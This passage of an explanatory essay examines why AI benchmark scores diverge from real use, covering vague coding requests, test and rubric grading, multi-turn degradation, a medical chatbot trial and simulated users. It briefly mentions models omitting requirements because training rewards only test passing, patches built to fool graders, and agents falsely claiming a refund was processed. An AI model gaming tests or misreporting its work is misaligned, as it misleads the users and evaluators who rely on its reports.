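It's hard to predict how much vague requests would lower the best models' scores. Among the seven models, the stronger ones generally lost more points because they had higher scores to begin with. A much better model might lose almost nothing, because it could infer the desired behaviour from the surrounding code or because it had memorised the fix. When Chen and colleagues reworded Verified's issues and disguised the code by renaming, reordering and rewriting parts of it, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes didn't lower success on tasks newer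 than the models, which suggests that the models had been relying on memory. A model that has memorised a fix can reproduce it without a description of the desired behaviour. Testing leading models on these old tasks could therefore make vague requests look harmless, and new tasks would give a more trustworthy answer.

The rewritten requests may also be too easy. One begins "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing." It is short and informal, but it names the cause of the bug, which someone who has only seen the error message might not know. People who compared the rewritten requests with the tidied originals usually judged the new ones more casual, but this doesn't show that they could pass for real requests. For some Pro tasks, the agents also received the benchmark's notes on the interface, which include details most developers wouldn't give, such as the names of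 functions that the tests expect.

All this could make the real loss larger than 6.4 points, but the standing instructions and follow-up messages mentioned earlier could make it smaller. I trust the direction of the result, and the importance of desired behaviour, more than the exact size of the drop.

### When a reasonable answer fails the tests

Hidden tests can also reject a reasonable fix when the request leaves the desired behavior open. Suppose an agent receives "repair form crashes when there's no photo, fix it". The agent could let tenants send reports without photos, or show them a message asking for one. Both changes stop the crash, but the second fails if the tests come from a developer who chose to accept reports without photos.

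Removing the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 points, or about 15 of the 192 bugs for each model. In some of those cases the agent may have misunderstood the problem, and in others it may have made a sensible choice that differed from the original developer's. The score counts both as failures, but engineers could read the failed patches and sort them in a few days.

Counting a sensible choice as a failure is unfair if the claim is that the agent is less competent with vague requests. But if the claim is that users get what they need less often, the failure may be real. A housing company that wanted to accept every report did not get what it needed, even if the message about photos was sensible. Another company might have been happy with either version, though, and the tests record only what one developer decided.

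OpenAI's audit of Pro counts a task as broken if the prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. Kim and colleagues deliberately remove such requirements to make the requests realistic. A benchmark that grades with fixed tests therefore has to trade realism against fairness, because its tests will reject good work more often as its requests become more like what people type.

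*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, can be used to judge what a reader could infer from a request. It looks for behaviour that the developers' fix includes but no official test checks, and writes a new test for it. It then counts how many models omit that behaviour from most of their passing patches. If few do, the requirement could evidently be inferred and the official tests were too weak, but if many do, the request was probably too vague. The method can fail because the models might all misinterpret a request in the same way, or identify a requirement but leave it out because their training rewards them only for passing tests.

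Graders can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of fixed tests. *sudo L7* (2026) does this for 60 open-ended coding tasks, including 17 terse instructions and 23 conversational requests. Each task has its own rubric, with a median of 22 criteria, which the agent never sees. For the repair form, one criterion might be that a missing photo no longer crashes the site, which either fix would satisfy, and another that the agent didn't redesign the whole page. In 55 of the 60 tasks, an agent can write working code and still fail because of poor judgement. But someone has to choose the criteria, and one that requires tenants to be able to skip the photo would reject the other fix.

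Test makers can check for that mistake by running the grader on answers already known to be right or wrong. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks written by practising engineers. The median request is 148 words, so these requests still contain far more than "fix it". Nearly half the tasks come with extra patches that the grader must classify correctly, including alternative solutions, lazy ones and deliberate attempts to fool it. For the repair form, the alternative would be the message asking for a photo, and a lazy patch might just hide the error. If the grader rejected the message, the engineer would have to loosen the criteria or say in the request that photos are optional. These tasks are also harder than Verified's, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3 percent.

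The best response to a vague request may be a question. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing or unclear information. When the goal was missing or unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, but the incomplete runs include those in which the agent stopped to ask for information it needed. When a constraint was missing or unclear, such as a rule about what the agent must not do, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraint fell by 73.0 points. By completion rate alone, an agent that guesses and breaks an unstated rule looks better than one that asks. An agent that only asked "Should tenants be able to send the form without a photo?" would also fail any SWE-bench task, because the bug would still be there.

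## How needs emerge over a conversation

Each SWE-bench task is a single message, so an agent that asks whether tenants may leave out the photo gets no answer. Real users can reply, and they often have more to say even when the agent hasn't asked. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler gets her shortened email back and types "keep the dates in". She wanted the dates all along but hadn't thought to mention them. She then finds the new version angrier than she expected and asks for a softer tone. Finally, she remembers that a neighbour got money off his rent and asks for the email to request the same.

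She could have put the dates in her first message if she had been careful. She couldn't have included the other two requests, because she noticed the problem with the tone only when she saw a draft, and she didn't yet want a rent reduction. A benchmark that puts all three requests into the opening message tests whether a model can satisfy a finished list of requirements, but not whether it can help her arrive at that list or change a draft without losing the parts she already liked.

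### Sessions in JetBrains editors

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, by JetBrains researchers Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), analyses 4,782 sessions between software engineers and the coding agents in the company's code editors. The engineer sent only one message in 50.9 percent of the sessions and at least three in 33 percent.

A single prompt is therefore the right format for about half the sessions. But most of the messages are in longer sessions. The engineers sent roughly 14,000 messages, about 4,000 of them in sessions of one or two messages and the rest, around 70 percent, in sessions of three or more.

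People also ask for a wider range of things in these sessions than SWE-bench Pro covers. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8 percent of the benchmark's tasks. A language model gave each of the engineers' messages one of 16 task types, and only about 45 percent were bug fixes (25.9 percent) or new features (18.9 percent). In the rest, people asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review some work or run a command, and they often switched between these within a session. The labels are rough, since three different models agreed on only 76.1 percent of them and nobody has checked them against human labels. Even so, labelling errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

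### A score for how well a benchmark matches its users

Slinko and colleagues compare a benchmark with real use on three distributions:

- *Session length* is the share of sessions with one message, two messages, and so on.
- *Task type* is the share of messages that ask for a bug fix, an explanation or some other kind of help.
- *Transitions* are the shares of the possible steps from one type to the next, such as a bug fix followed by a question.

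For each one, let P be the distribution in real use, Q the distribution in the benchmark, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The similarity is S = 1 − JSD, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The TaskFlow Alignment Score combines the similarities for length, type and transitions:

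score = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_transitions)^(1/3).

If the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.432. The cube root of that is about 0.756, so the score is about 76.

A score of 76 doesn't mean that the benchmark covers 76 percent of what people do. If half of users' messages ask for bug fixes and half ask questions, a benchmark with only bug fixes leaves out half of what people want, but its similarity for task type is still 0.69.

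Because the formula multiplies the similarities, a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. SWE-bench Pro scores zero because all its tasks have one message, and Slinko and colleagues compare it only with sessions of three or more. It would score higher against the full set of sessions, half of which have one message. The score also doesn't measure how people word their requests or whether they got what they needed, so a benchmark could reach 100 and still grade answers badly.

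### Splitting a coding task into steps

To make SWE-bench Pro more like these sessions, Slinko and colleagues had a language model divide each issue into three messages, which the agent received one at a time. Together, the messages had to preserve every requirement and add none, and the final tests stayed the same. This worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, attempted each task three times in each format.

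Splitting the task roughly doubled the cost. Its effect on the success rate varied by model and was mostly about as large as the difference between repeated runs. Slinko and colleagues ran no significance tests, so they could have missed a drop of two or three percentage points, but not a very large one.

They then added 454 questions about the code across 255 of the tasks. This raised the alignment score from 59.6 to 77.8, again without a stable change in the models' success at fixing the code. The models answered between 69.8 and 83.0 percent of the questions correctly, an ability the original benchmark could not measure.

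### Getting lost in conversation

An earlier and better-known experiment found that models did much worse when they received instructions in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took about 100 instructions for each of six tasks from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. They gave 15 models either the whole instruction at once or one piece at a time, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and choosing which piece to reveal next. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named the study one of its outstanding papers.

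In one of the maths items, taken from GSM8K, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The 2025 version of the study shows the item split into pieces. The first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the last piece listed is the melting. A model that answers before it receives that detail will say 3 hours. It then has to replace that answer with the correct one, 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

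Every model did worse on every task, and the average loss was 39 percent of the original score. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Task | All at once | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 70.7 |
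| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 13.3 |

When the models got all the pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain their lower scores in conversation. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model could answer after each message and got credit for its best attempt.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to measure *aptitude*, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, separately from *unreliability*, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks in a good run, but users can't tell whether they are getting one.

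Laban and colleagues call this a stress test and say that its conversations don't represent natural ones. They expect larger losses in real use, because their simulated user always supplies everything the model needs by the end. But real losses may not be larger, since a real user who saw "3 hours" might immediately say it was wrong.

### Reruns with newer models

The study's best models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well over a year old. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on the Python tasks.

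Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a larger drop on four of the six tasks, even though they revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell to 48.5 percent from about 91 percent. (They give 92.7 for the starting figure, but the four task scores in their table average 91.1.)

They argue that bigger models can't solve the problem, because a user's vague messages leave out information that no amount of reasoning can recover. That is true early in a conversation, but by the end of these tests the user has revealed everything. They had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear instruction, using rules learned from a few earlier failures, and GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6 percent, so most of the missing information must already have been in the conversation.

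The most recent rerun, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found smaller losses on all six tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study, so differences in the set-up evidently matter a good deal, and Luna's 13.7 shouldn't be compared with the original figures. Within the rerun, the newer models still lost points, but fewer than GPT-4o.

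Outside these six tasks, the evidence is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from patients' real questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up questions may have been harder.

### Why the two results differ

The content of each message is a more likely explanation for the JetBrains result than newer models, which can't be the whole explanation because GPT-5.2 did so badly. Slinko and colleagues required every message to give the agent something it could act on, given the work it had already done. By contrast, a piece such as "He's trying to get to 60 total" is no use by itself, and it may change the whole answer.

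In a small experiment that supports this, Laban and colleagues gave two models a German document to translate, two sentences at a time. Neither did noticeably worse than when it received the whole document at once. Each new message added to the translation without undoing any of it. The researchers expect performance to drop mainly when each new piece of information forces the model to revise its whole solution. A coding task split into workable steps probably requires such revision less often.

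A model's earlier replies can also improve or worsen its later ones. Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations after replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, but they rose by 22.3 points on commands to other software and fell by 13.3 on Python functions. Presumably an early guess at a command misleads the model later, whereas an early draft of a function gives it something to build on. A coding agent has even more to build on, because it works in files that it can reopen and test.

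The third difference is effort. When tasks were split, the agents in the JetBrains pilot did about twice as much work, measured by cost, to reach the same success rate. Splitting may well have made the tasks harder in some ways while giving the agents more chances to get them right.

Models can complete more tasks when they get extra chances to work on them. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 recent models 61 coding tasks in three ways, with the same final requirements each time. The models completed 40.3 percent of the tasks when they got all the requirements at the start, and 51.6 percent when the requirements arrived in stages. They completed 64.1 percent when the simulated user also reported failures. Those reports came from the benchmark's own tests, so they gave the models help that they didn't have when they got all the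 requirements at the start.

However, models can still do worse on coding tasks when instructions arrive in stages. *FronTalk* (2026) tests models on building web pages through conversation. Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 42 and 48, compared with 76 in the single-turn version. The model is old and the conversations could exceed 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the result is a reason not to conclude that agents can now handle any coding task given in stages.

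Gradual requests also cause failures that a single prompt can't reveal. When the model softens the tone of the tenant's email, it might drop the dates she has just asked it to keep. Feng and colleagues repeatedly rechecked features that had already worked, and 11.4 percent of those features failed a later check. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six mostly weaker models in eight-turn conversations and found that something that had worked before broke in 40 to 73 percent of tasks.

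### Whose conversations should a leaderboard use?

Slinko and colleagues conclude that no universal realistic benchmark for coding agents exists. They applied their labels to three public collections of coding sessions, and the mix of labels differed in each. SpecStory resembled the JetBrains sessions but had more planning. In DataClaw, people mostly sent short messages telling the agent to run things. In SWE-chat, running things and planning dominated. The products and users differ, so none of the collections can serve as the standard for the others. Slinko and colleagues want benchmark makers to name the users they have in mind, measure how those people work, and publish the result with a date.

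This is good advice, but the word "universal" needs care. A company with users everywhere could pool all their sessions and build a test that fairly represents average use but might suit hardly any of its customers. A team that mostly wants code reviews learns little from an average in which reviews are rare. Slinko and colleagues also recommend separate tests for rare but dangerous requests, such as a command that deletes files.

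As with the health questions, a different mix of uses changes a general leaderboard's ranking only if models have different strengths. The JetBrains pilot found no stable change in how the models compared. Feng and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a change, but only below first place. GPT-6 Astra came first in all three of their settings, so a buyer who wanted the most successful model could have used any of the three rankings. DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, was eighth, with 37.7 percent, when it got every requirement at the start, and tied for second, with 70.5 percent, when the requirements came in stages with corrections. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so some of the movement in the rankings is chance.

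A single success rate also leaves out how much the user had to do and pay. In the same study, Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3 completed similar shares of the tasks with corrections, but GLM 5.3 used about seven times as many tokens per success. A general leaderboard would be more useful if it listed separate results for single requests, staged requests and corrections, along with the cost and number of messages for each. Buyers could then weight the results by how their own staff work.

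Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, build tests from recordings of individual people's sessions. From each recording, they work out what the person wanted and what made them object, and a simulated user then responds to a new agent accordingly. Across 58 recorded tasks, which of five models did best depended on how the person had worked, for instance whether they gave details at the start or only when something came up. Dividing 58 tasks by working style leaves few in each group, so the result is a weak basis for choosing a model.

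They also showed 16 coding agent users replays of their own sessions with three different agents. Fourteen changed their ranking of the agents, and ten changed their first choice. The original rankings were partly guesses, so almost any detailed evidence might have changed some minds. A follow-up could check whether the ten were happier with their new first choice after a month of work.

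## What trials with real users show, and whether simulated users can replace them

Testers can check directly whether a benchmark score predicts useful help by giving people the system and measuring how well they do with it. Researchers at Oxford did this for medical advice, where models already had excellent exam scores.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Each participant played the person who falls ill in one or two of ten everyday scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions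 behind their choice.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from their combined list.

The team randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The team also gave the scenarios to the models with no person involved.

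| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

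The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 percent interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, people chose correctly 43.0 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

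### Where the information got lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 94.9 percent of cases when the models worked alone, about 69 percent when they talked with a person, and under 34.5 percent in people's final answers. The share therefore fell more between the conversation and the final answer than it did when the models had to learn about the case from a person.

To study the first loss, the team read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

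Two participants given the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and the model could have asked the first about that.

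The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two others wrote mostly about a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

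Exam questions can't reveal either loss, because they supply a complete case history and the model's answer goes straight to a grader, without a worried person having to interpret it.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

The team also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They found 236 questions in MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. In 56 of 60 comparisons, a model's accuracy on these questions was higher than its users' accuracy on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored over 80 percent while its users scored under 20 percent.

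The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with how well people did from one scenario to the next. This evidence is weakened by the small number of questions on some topics. With only 6 questions on tinnitus and 10 on bleeding around the brain, even a good exam would have given noisy scores. The trial also had too few models to show whether an exam would rank them in the same order as real users' results.

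For the other comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. It was given the scenario, told to use lay language and not invent symptoms, and assigned one of the three models to consult. The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time. They still lost some information, since the models alone had named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases.

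The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose correctly either in all ten attempts or in none. They were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. A slope of 1 between the two groups' scores would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for conditions. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

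### How much the result depends on the design

The scoring probably exaggerates the drop from 94.9 percent to under 34.5 percent. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a model that lists five possibilities has more chances to be right than a person who names one or two. The course of action is a fairer comparison because models and people both had to choose exactly one option. Accuracy there fell from 56.3 percent to under 44.2 percent, and the drop wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3. The comparison with the control group also avoids the scoring problem, since both groups were people answering the same questions.

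Acting out an illness could have affected the result in either direction. Unlike real patients, participants could copy from a written description of their symptoms. But they could only reread that description when asked a question, whereas someone in real pain can press the spot to check. This may have put the chatbot users at a greater disadvantage than the people who typed a few keywords into a search engine. Participants also had less reason to be careful than someone frightened about their own health, although this applies to the control group too.

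The models date from 2024, and today's models know more. But lack of knowledge can't explain most of the failure to name conditions, because the old models nearly always succeeded when given the whole case. A newer model would help more if it asked better questions and gave clearer advice. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose the right level of care 6.4 percentage points more often when given messages like those patients write than when given exam-style questions. This suggests that exams don't always overstate a model's ability, but no patient had to understand or act on the answers.

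Some people benefit a great deal from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. Medical students have learned which details matter and can judge whether a suggestion fits. The Oxford result therefore applies to members of the public and doesn't show that people in general fail to benefit from a model's knowledge.

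### Chatbots that ask for context

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history matched the final one.

Models often don't ask for more information when they should. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations cut off partway through. Even with a short instruction about the task, the models asked for more information in only 33.5 percent of the cases where that was the right response, and more often recommended care too early.

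In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) built a chatbot that asks users for context. They ran four studies with 163 people who brought their own health questions. In the first, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before giving any answer. In the second, the chatbot gave answers and asked questions in the same message, and only one person in ten directly answered the questions. Some people hadn't noticed the questions among the long answers, and one thought they were rhetorical.

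The final version of the chatbot put its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. In a study, 130 people each used both this chatbot and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7 percent of its first replies, compared with 8.0 percent for ordinary Gemini. People found the new chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but showed no clear preference when asked which they would use for a future question.

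The study collected ratings but didn't check whether people came away with a more accurate idea of what was wrong. The two-column layout could also explain part of the difference. Still, the study shows that asking the right question isn't enough if the user doesn't notice it, and a benchmark that grades only the text of the reply would miss that.

A larger Google trial kept the layout the same. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. In the structured conversations, the model had instructions to ask about the visit, explain what to expect and draw up a list of questions for the doctor, while in the others it had only minimal instructions. Clinicians who didn't know about the study design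 judged 67.2 percent of the structured conversations comprehensive, compared with 50.6 percent of the others. Among the patients who answered a survey, 73.8 percent felt prepared after a structured conversation, compared with 57.0 percent after one with minimal instructions.

Both groups used the same model, so a health company couldn't have used its benchmark score to tell which version would leave patients better prepared. But both groups had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either version is better than none. Only about half of the conversations led to a survey response. The clinicians' ratings and the patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so one can't simply substitute for the other.

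In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 of 114 patients at a clinic completed a conversation with AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients. The participants tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients. The completion rate shows that many patients will talk to such a system, a first step towards finding out whether it helps them.

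### A laboratory trial with novices

The same gap between tests and use matters for safety. Leading models do better than experts on some written tests of biology and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. Regulators and AI companies worry that such models could help beginners do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps people with little laboratory experience do practical work.

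In one randomized trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, used either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025. They worked on a set of laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core set (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The estimated ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave a modest benefit. Someone relying on written tests alone might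 have expected a much larger benefit.

Practical work needs manual skills that a written test doesn't measure. The novices also struggled to get accurate, specific answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The result is weak evidence of how helpful the much stronger models of late 2026 would be. But it shows that a developer can't judge the size of the risk from a written test. The difference between written test results and practical results could shrink as models improve and people get better at using them.

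### How a simulated user works

A trial with 39 four-hour laboratory sessions is too slow to repeat for every new model, so developers often test agents with simulated users, which can hold thousands of conversations overnight. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench uses simulated users in 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

For each task, a language model plays a customer, based on a description of the customer and what they want. It might be told to exchange a kettle for a larger one, or return it if the larger one is sold out. The agent being tested can search and change the company's database, but it doesn't see the customer's instructions. The simulated customer is supposed to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and end the conversation once it has achieved its goal. The scoring program checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer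 any information the task required.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that this simulated customer can't give up on its goal. A real shopper might hear the price of the larger kettle and keep the old one. The paper compared simulated customers with records of real purchases and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who did not buy.

The simulated customer may also break its instructions. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), it did so in nearly a quarter of the conversations counted as successes for the agent. Some agents may therefore get credit for a task that the customer made easier or somewhat different from the one intended.

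### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in both cases. The table shows some of the differences between people and GPT-4o as customers.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
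|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People tended to write something like "I need help with a return under Sarah", while simulators often gave a full name, email address, order number and date in one message. When something went wrong, people were more likely than simulators to complain, while simulators were more likely to politely suggest another way. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8 percent with the easiest one.

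To summarise how lifelike a simulator is, Zhou and colleagues compare it with people on many such measures. If M is the simulator's value and H is the human value, the similarity is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For politeness, GPT-4o gets 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. They average these similarities within four kinds of behaviour, then combine them with two other scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly weak model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

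Simulated users resemble people more closely in the length of their conversations. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated and real customers sent similar numbers of messages, of similar length, on the shop tasks. But the simulated customers were about twice as likely as people to use polite words or ask a question.

The choice of simulator also affected the agent's score. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore report a gain of almost nine points by changing only the simulator.

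### Which people the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks GPT-4o had always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. GPT-4o's average success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was therefore 50 percent by design.

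With speakers of Standard American English, the agent's success rate was 50.6 percent, almost exactly the same as with the simulator. With speakers of African American Vernacular English it was 39.4 percent, and for those aged 55 and over it was 33.4 percent. The difference between the dialects remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. A company that tested only with the simulator would estimate the average success rate correctly for one group of customers but would not learn that the agent served another group much worse.

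An accurate average can also hide errors on individual tasks. To measure these, the team calculated

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of conversations at that level. The result was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Part of this error comes from how the team chose the tasks. American participants succeeded on 30.8 percent of the tasks that the agent had failed five times out of five with a simulated customer. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, so the agent would probably have succeeded on some of these tasks if it had tried again with the same simulator. The difference between dialects is more convincing, because all participants got tasks from the same set.

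The team also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 percent of those with people. People caused most of their own failures, for instance by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. Some of these errors may come from the role-play, though real customers also confuse agents in these ways. A participant who forgets to ask for the second item on a list has failed the task, but a real customer who doesn't ask for it may not want it.

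### More realistic simulators

Developers can try to fix a simulator by changing its instructions. Seshadri and colleagues told theirs to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on everything they had learned about human customers and tried them on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

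Another approach is to train a model on what people have typed to chatbots. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), an overview of this research, describes user models trained this way that substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance. Lower scores don't necessarily mean that the simulated users are more realistic, because a simulator can also make a test harder by playing the user badly. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models and found that agents did worse with them than with people. They attribute this mainly to the models' trouble following the role-playing instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

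Simulators also rate the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher marks than people did for how human it seemed and whether the user would use it again. People also thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench's scoring program marked as failures. The program was probably wrong about some of these, since the benchmark has known flaws, but customers also can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly says it has processed a refund.

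### Do the rankings survive?

A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score would still rank the agents correctly. Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulators get the ranking right, because each measured people's success with only one agent. Other researchers have compared rankings from simulated and real users, with mixed results.

*PRISM-X* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between people's overall preferences among models and those of simulated users who held their own conversations. That is encouraging, but the rankings covered only four models, and a high correlation is much easier to get with so few.

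*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models handle people's emotions. Its ranking of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with a ranking based on people's choices when Qwen3-Max simulated the user, and 0.70 when DeepSeek V4 Pro did. The two simulated rankings correlated more closely with each other, at 0.93. Campbell and Fiske warned that tests can agree because they share a method, and two simulators can likewise agree because they share blind spots. Two models that ranked in the middle with both simulators came first and second with people, which checking one simulator against the other would not have revealed.

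In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user ranks search systems, and the reference is a ranking by official assessors at NIST. The paper uses Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of systems. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

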